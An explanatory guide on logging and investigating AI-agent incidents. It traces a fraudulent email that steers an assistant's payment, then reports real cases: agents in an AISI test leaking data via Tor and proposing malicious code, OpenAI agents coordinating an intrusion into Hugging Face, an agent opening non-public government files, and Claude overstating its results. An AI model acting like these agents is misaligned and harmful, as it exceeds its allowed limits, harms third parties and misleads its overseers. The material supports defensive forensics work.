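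Destroying a key to erase one person's data works poorly when an entry mentions several people. The fraudulent email might mention Ana, her manager and a supplier who trades under their own name. If any one of their keys can decrypt the entry, destroying Ana's key doesn't erase it. If decrypting it takes all three keys, destroying one at that person's request erases the text for everybody. The firm can encrypt some fields separately, such as the manager's approval, but it can't easily divide a sentence that mentions two people.

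An investigator can also no longer search the text freely. To find every run that contained a phrase from the fraudulent email, the software would have to decrypt the text of all 10,000 employees. If the short entries list document identifiers unencrypted, the investigator can search them for email 5120 and request only the keys for those runs.

Destroying a key can't be undone, and the person requesting it might be under investigation. The firm should therefore check for open investigations and legal holds first, and have a second person confirm.

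### Studying patterns without reading conversations

Some questions that logs can help answer don't concern any particular person. For example, a firm may want to know what its staff use the assistant for, or whether many of them are receiving the same kind of suspicious email.

Anthropic's Clio system, described in December 2024, lets analysts answer questions about conversations with Claude by viewing groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves. A model first summarizes each conversation and notes features such as its topic. Clio then computes embeddings of the summaries and groups similar ones. Another model writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups with too few people or conversations and does a final check for identifying information.

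Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts generating spam for search engines. Each conversation looked unremarkable, but together they formed a clear pattern. For this kind of enforcement, authorized staff could trace a group of conversations back to the accounts involved.

An aggregate can't show who approved invoice 4411. Clio's minimum group size would probably also hide a single fraudulent email, because a single case resembles the personal details that Clio is designed to remove. Clio also needs access to the conversations while it runs, so it limits what analysts see, but the organization still needs a retention policy.

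### Who may read the log

Least privilege applies to people who read logs as much as to agents, because a log combines material that the firm's other systems keep separate.

| Reader | What they can see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her own requests, and what the assistant did for her | Other people's details hidden |
| Ana's manager | Payments sent for approval | No general access to her prompts |
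| Developer | Timings and errors | Text only from test runs |
| Auditor | Short entries, and text for a chosen sample | Read only, for the period of the audit |
| Investigator | Text from the runs under investigation | Case number, a colleague's approval, access that expires |
| Privacy officer | The record of who read what | No access to the text itself |

The first row is easy to overlook. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to see what an agent did with their authority and contest the result. Ana may also be the first to notice a payment she never asked for. In any case, the GDPR gives her a right to a copy of her personal data.

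Each read of the logs should create an entry with the reader's identity, the case number, the search and the number of results. The entry shouldn't copy the text the reader saw, or the record of reads would become another sensitive archive. Someone outside the investigation team should review this record, because an investigator could otherwise look up a neighbor or a former partner unnoticed. A search for one employee's name with no open case would be a warning sign, as would an export of 50,000 entries.

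A firm may also let a language model search its logs. That model will also read the fraudulent email and any planted instructions that earlier software recorded. It should have no tools for sending messages or changing records, and it should have access only to what the person asking may see.

### When the log becomes a way to watch staff

An employee's prompts show when and how fast she works and what she doesn't understand. They may also include questions about a medical appointment or her notice period. A firm that collected these prompts to investigate fraud can't assume it may also use them in her performance review, because the GDPR restricts reusing personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one.

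In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work messaging account and dismissed him. The company had banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it told him in advance that it might read the content of his messages. The European court found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. It asked whether the employer had given notice, had a legitimate reason and could have used a less intrusive method, but it did not forbid monitoring.

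Ana's firm could intrude less by searching the short entries for refused payments before reading anybody's prompts. It should also tell staff what it records, how long it keeps the records and who can read them. If it used AI to score employees from their logs, that system could count as high-risk under the AI Act, which lists tools for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behavior.

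Heavy monitoring can also make the log less complete. Employees who believe their manager reads every prompt may switch to a personal chatbot account, where the firm can't control access or record what they type.

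## Reconstructing an incident from the logs

In the record of Ana's payment, the gate refused the fraudster's account and the firm paid the right supplier. Suppose instead that the 900 went to the fraudster's account, 7702. Five weeks later, the real supplier calls to ask why nobody has paid invoice 4411, which the firm's accounts system lists as settled.

### From the supplier's call to the email

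1. Preserve the records. The investigator suspends automatic deletion for everything connected with the invoice, including the fraudulent email, old versions of the policy and the edit history of the supplier register. The firm asks its bank and model provider to keep their copies too, though the provider may already have deleted its own.
2. Stop further payments. The fraudster never held a token, so changing Ana's password would achieve nothing. The firm revokes the assistant's payments:create permission for all users, cancels payments still in the queue and hides the email from search without deleting it. It also asks the bank to recall the 900, though after five weeks the money has probably gone.
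3. Find the payment. A search of the payment service's log for invoice 4411 returns one entry, with account 7702, the bank's reference and the run identifier. The bank statement confirms the transfer.
4. Follow the run back to the email. The gate's entry for the same run gives email 5120 as the source of the account number. The vector store's entry shows that the store returned this email for Ana's query at 09:14:05.
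5. Find everyone else affected. Email 5120 turns up in 14 runs by nine employees, and three of those runs, including Ana's, paid account 7702. A separate search for the account number finds a fourth payment, in a run that never retrieved email 5120. The fraudster had sent a second email.
6. Test the payment against policy. The gate allowed it under policy 37, which had no rule about the register. But the firm had adopted policy 38 three days before the payment, and this gate server never loaded it. The register's edit history gives the supplier's account that morning as 3141, so rule 3 of policy 38 would have refused the payment.

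The payment therefore broke the firm's policy, although Ana did nothing wrong and the gate applied its rules correctly. The gate did not log the supplier's account because policy 37 never looked it up, so the investigator needed the register's history.

If an intruder is still active, the firm has to cut off access first, even if it loses some evidence. Otherwise it should copy a machine's disk and logs before anyone reinstalls the software.

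The trail would be longer if the assistant had read the email in an earlier run and saved the new account number in its memory. The log of Ana's run would then list a memory as the source, and the investigator would need that memory's list of sources. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping the original messages for as long as any memory drawn from them exists, which could be well beyond the firm's usual retention period.

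### Where a missing field stops the inquiry

Each row below removes one field and leaves the rest of the log intact.

| Missing field | Where the inquiry stops | What the investigator can try |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | At the payment | Match times and amounts, which fails if several runs paid similar sums at once |
| Source of the account number | At the gate's entry | Search the run's saved prompts for 7702 |
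| Texts returned by each search | At Ana's own run | Repeat everyone's old searches, although the index has changed |
| User ID | At 14 runs by unknown people | Compare the runs with sign-in records |
| Policy version | Before a verdict | Look for a record of what each gate server had loaded |

Without the policy version in the logs, everyone at the firm would assume that policy 38 applied, and they might spend days looking for a bug in the gate or an insider who tampered with it.

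### Why running the model again may give a different answer

An investigator can't reliably establish what happened by giving the assistant Ana's request again, because the second run could easily differ from the first. A model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. Operators can make it always pick the most likely token by setting a value called temperature to zero, but the output can still vary.

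The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of its additions. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text may then change.

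For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. When they fixed the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical.

A customer usually can't control the provider's arithmetic. The provider may also have retired the model version, and the firm's mailbox and register will have changed. Data left on the server can also affect the model's decisions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which stored computation from an abandoned step changed 25 of 63 decisions, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Clearing that data fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly in long sessions that keep such data after an agent abandons a step.

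The firm therefore has to store what the model received and returned at each step, along with every tool result. An investigator can feed these saved outputs through the harness and gate, using dummy tools so that the rerun doesn't pay the fraudster again. The harness and gate are ordinary code, so they give the same result from the same inputs, as long as the test also supplies the original time and settings. The investigator could confirm in this way that policy 38 would have refused the payment.

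Rerunning the model is still useful for estimating how often it makes a mistake. If it chooses account 7702 in 60 of 100 runs from Ana's saved prompt, the firm should expect the error to recur. If an updated assistant never chooses it in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### How well people and models find the faulty step

Ana's run has only a few steps, but an agent may take hundreds. The Who&When benchmark, introduced in 2025, contains logs of multi-agent systems that failed at a task. People labeled each log with the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. The first three methods tested on it named the right agent in at most 53.5% of cases and found the right step in at most 14.2%.

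Later methods do better by analyzing causes instead of looking for suspicious text. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) asks a model which correction would have made the task succeed. This method found the right step in about 29% of failures by hand-built systems and 47% of failures by automatically generated ones. Shah and Kathrotia report that DeFA, a newer method that traces a failure backward through the steps it depended on, was the most accurate of those compared on Who&When.

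| Test | What the method works from | Correct step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, first methods | Conversation logs of real failures | 14.2% |
| Who&When, *Abduct, Act, Predict* | The same kind of logs | About 29% and 47% |
| Shah and Kathrotia, full records | Runs with planted faults and recorded links between steps | 98.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia's software had an easier task than methods tested on Who&When, so its 98.3% doesn't show a sevenfold improvement in reading logs. Methods tested on Who&When have to infer which message influenced which decision, whereas the software could follow recorded links and faced only six kinds of planted fault. Checks that needed no model found 91.7% of the faulty steps, but they missed cases in which a summary reworded one of the user's conditions and lost its meaning. When the researchers removed the records of what summaries had changed, the full system's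 score fell to 83.3%.

Errors that cause no visible failure are harder to trace to a particular step. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of code changes that passed their tests but contained security holes. The holes rarely originated in the step that edited the code. Judges agreed more often on the kind of error than on the exact step, and agreed least when the record contained only the finished file. The *Hearsay* tests found that models can explain a failure well and still rely on a false record.

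All these tests can find the faulty step only if it is in the run. In Ana's case, one cause was a policy update that had failed three days earlier, and reading her run's log would not reveal it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an investigation that began with a network alert on July 28, 2026. AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Colleagues began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

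Staff then used automated scans and expert reading to review all 122 runs of the test, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The project's maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agents stayed within their sandbox. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had not told them to leave real people alone. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure because the agents could do far more than their task required. The lack of a written limit also made it harder to turn the review into a compliance check. A log can show that an agent contacted a stranger, but without such a limit, reviewers have to decide afterwards whether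 the contact was out of bounds.

The transcripts showed that one agent had left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found, so the runs were not independent. Some prompts also wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), but for these two reasons that rate is a poor guide to how it would behave elsewhere.

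AISI could not determine from the transcripts when the agent understood it was acting on the real internet, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. Nobody was watching the runs live, and general network monitoring caught the behavior three days after it began on July 25. AISI is now adding live monitoring and checking past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed.

### The Binance theft

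Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. Binance published an incident report five days later, and *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes it at length. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies it, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

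The report dates the first intrusion to June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they reached a second engineer through a fake job interview. On October 20, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of the first engineer and another colleague. Nine days later, they used a stolen credential to run a script against the service that signs transfers.

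Binance's records were evidently good enough to date each stage afterwards, but its public report gives much less detail about the AI tool. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, a commentator's analysis, points out that the report doesn't explain how the attackers used the tool. A firm with a similar tool would want to know whether it acted under the second engineer's identity or its own, and why either identity could affect a colleague's computer. Binance may know the answers and have chosen not to publish them.

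Muncaster reports that Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, revoked engineers' tokens and replaced the affected devices. The rebuild doesn't establish that the tool's permissions were too broad, because a company would rebuild a compromised tool in any case. Bulusu (2026) reports in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* that three outside security firms are now reviewing Binance's procedures.

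### An espionage campaign seen from the provider's side

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in customer accounts that used its coding agent, Claude Code. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the espionage campaign, banned the accounts and notified affected organizations. In its November report, it concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted about 30 organizations and broken into a small number of them.

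No single victim could have seen that pattern. Anthropic's records linked the targets and showed that the model did an estimated 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

A provider's logs show what a model wrote more reliably than what it achieved. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the targets' records were a better source on whether an intrusion had succeeded. Anthropic's public report contained few technical details, such as network addresses, that other organizations could search for in their logs, and some security researchers criticized it for that.

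### When several companies hold the records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goli reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and that OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20. An investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which Hugging Face could not have learned from its own logs.

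The delay was much longer in Australia. An OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines opened non-public files on a government portal on June 18. Nobody notified Services Australia, the agency concerned, until September 10, 84 days later. An agency that deleted its access logs after 60 days would have had no record of the access to compare with OpenAI's account.

Two companies rarely share a run identifier, so investigators must match times, network addresses and request numbers. They first need to compare the companies' clocks, since a 30-second difference could lead them to match a request to the wrong reply. Bhushan recommends that every log identify the person, the agent and the running program separately, and preserve the chain of delegation between them. This helps when companies cooperate, as Ana's firm and its bank would, but it helps less when an agent goes beyond its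 task, because it may not identify itself honestly to the company it contacts.

Ana's firm can prepare by agreeing with its bank, mail host and model provider on whom to call and how quickly each will preserve its logs.

### How many firms are ready

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In the survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Most respondents (62%) agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, which helps explain the gap.

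The survey appears to come from Illumio, whose vice president comments on the results. Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits when firms worry about what their agents can reach. The 49% figure also reflects respondents' beliefs about their own systems, which few of them will have tested. A firm could test itself by picking a past payment at random and timing how long it takes to find out who requested it, which rule applied and where the account number came from.

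### Deadlines for reporting

Several laws require a report before most investigations are complete.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organizations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Companies in sectors such as energy, health and digital services | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later |
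| SEC Form 8-K | Companies listed in the US | Four business days after deciding that a cyber incident is material |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI, once those rules apply | Usually 15 days after learning of a serious incident, and sooner for deaths |

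The theft of 900 from Ana's firm would not by itself be a breach of personal data. But the firm would probably have 72 hours to notify the regulator if the investigator checked the other 13 runs that retrieved the email and found that the assistant had sent a colleague's disciplinary note to someone outside the firm.

The GDPR lets a firm report what it knows first and add details later. The notice should include, where possible, the approximate number of people affected. If the log doesn't record which texts each search returned, the firm may have to count everyone whose file the assistant could have opened.
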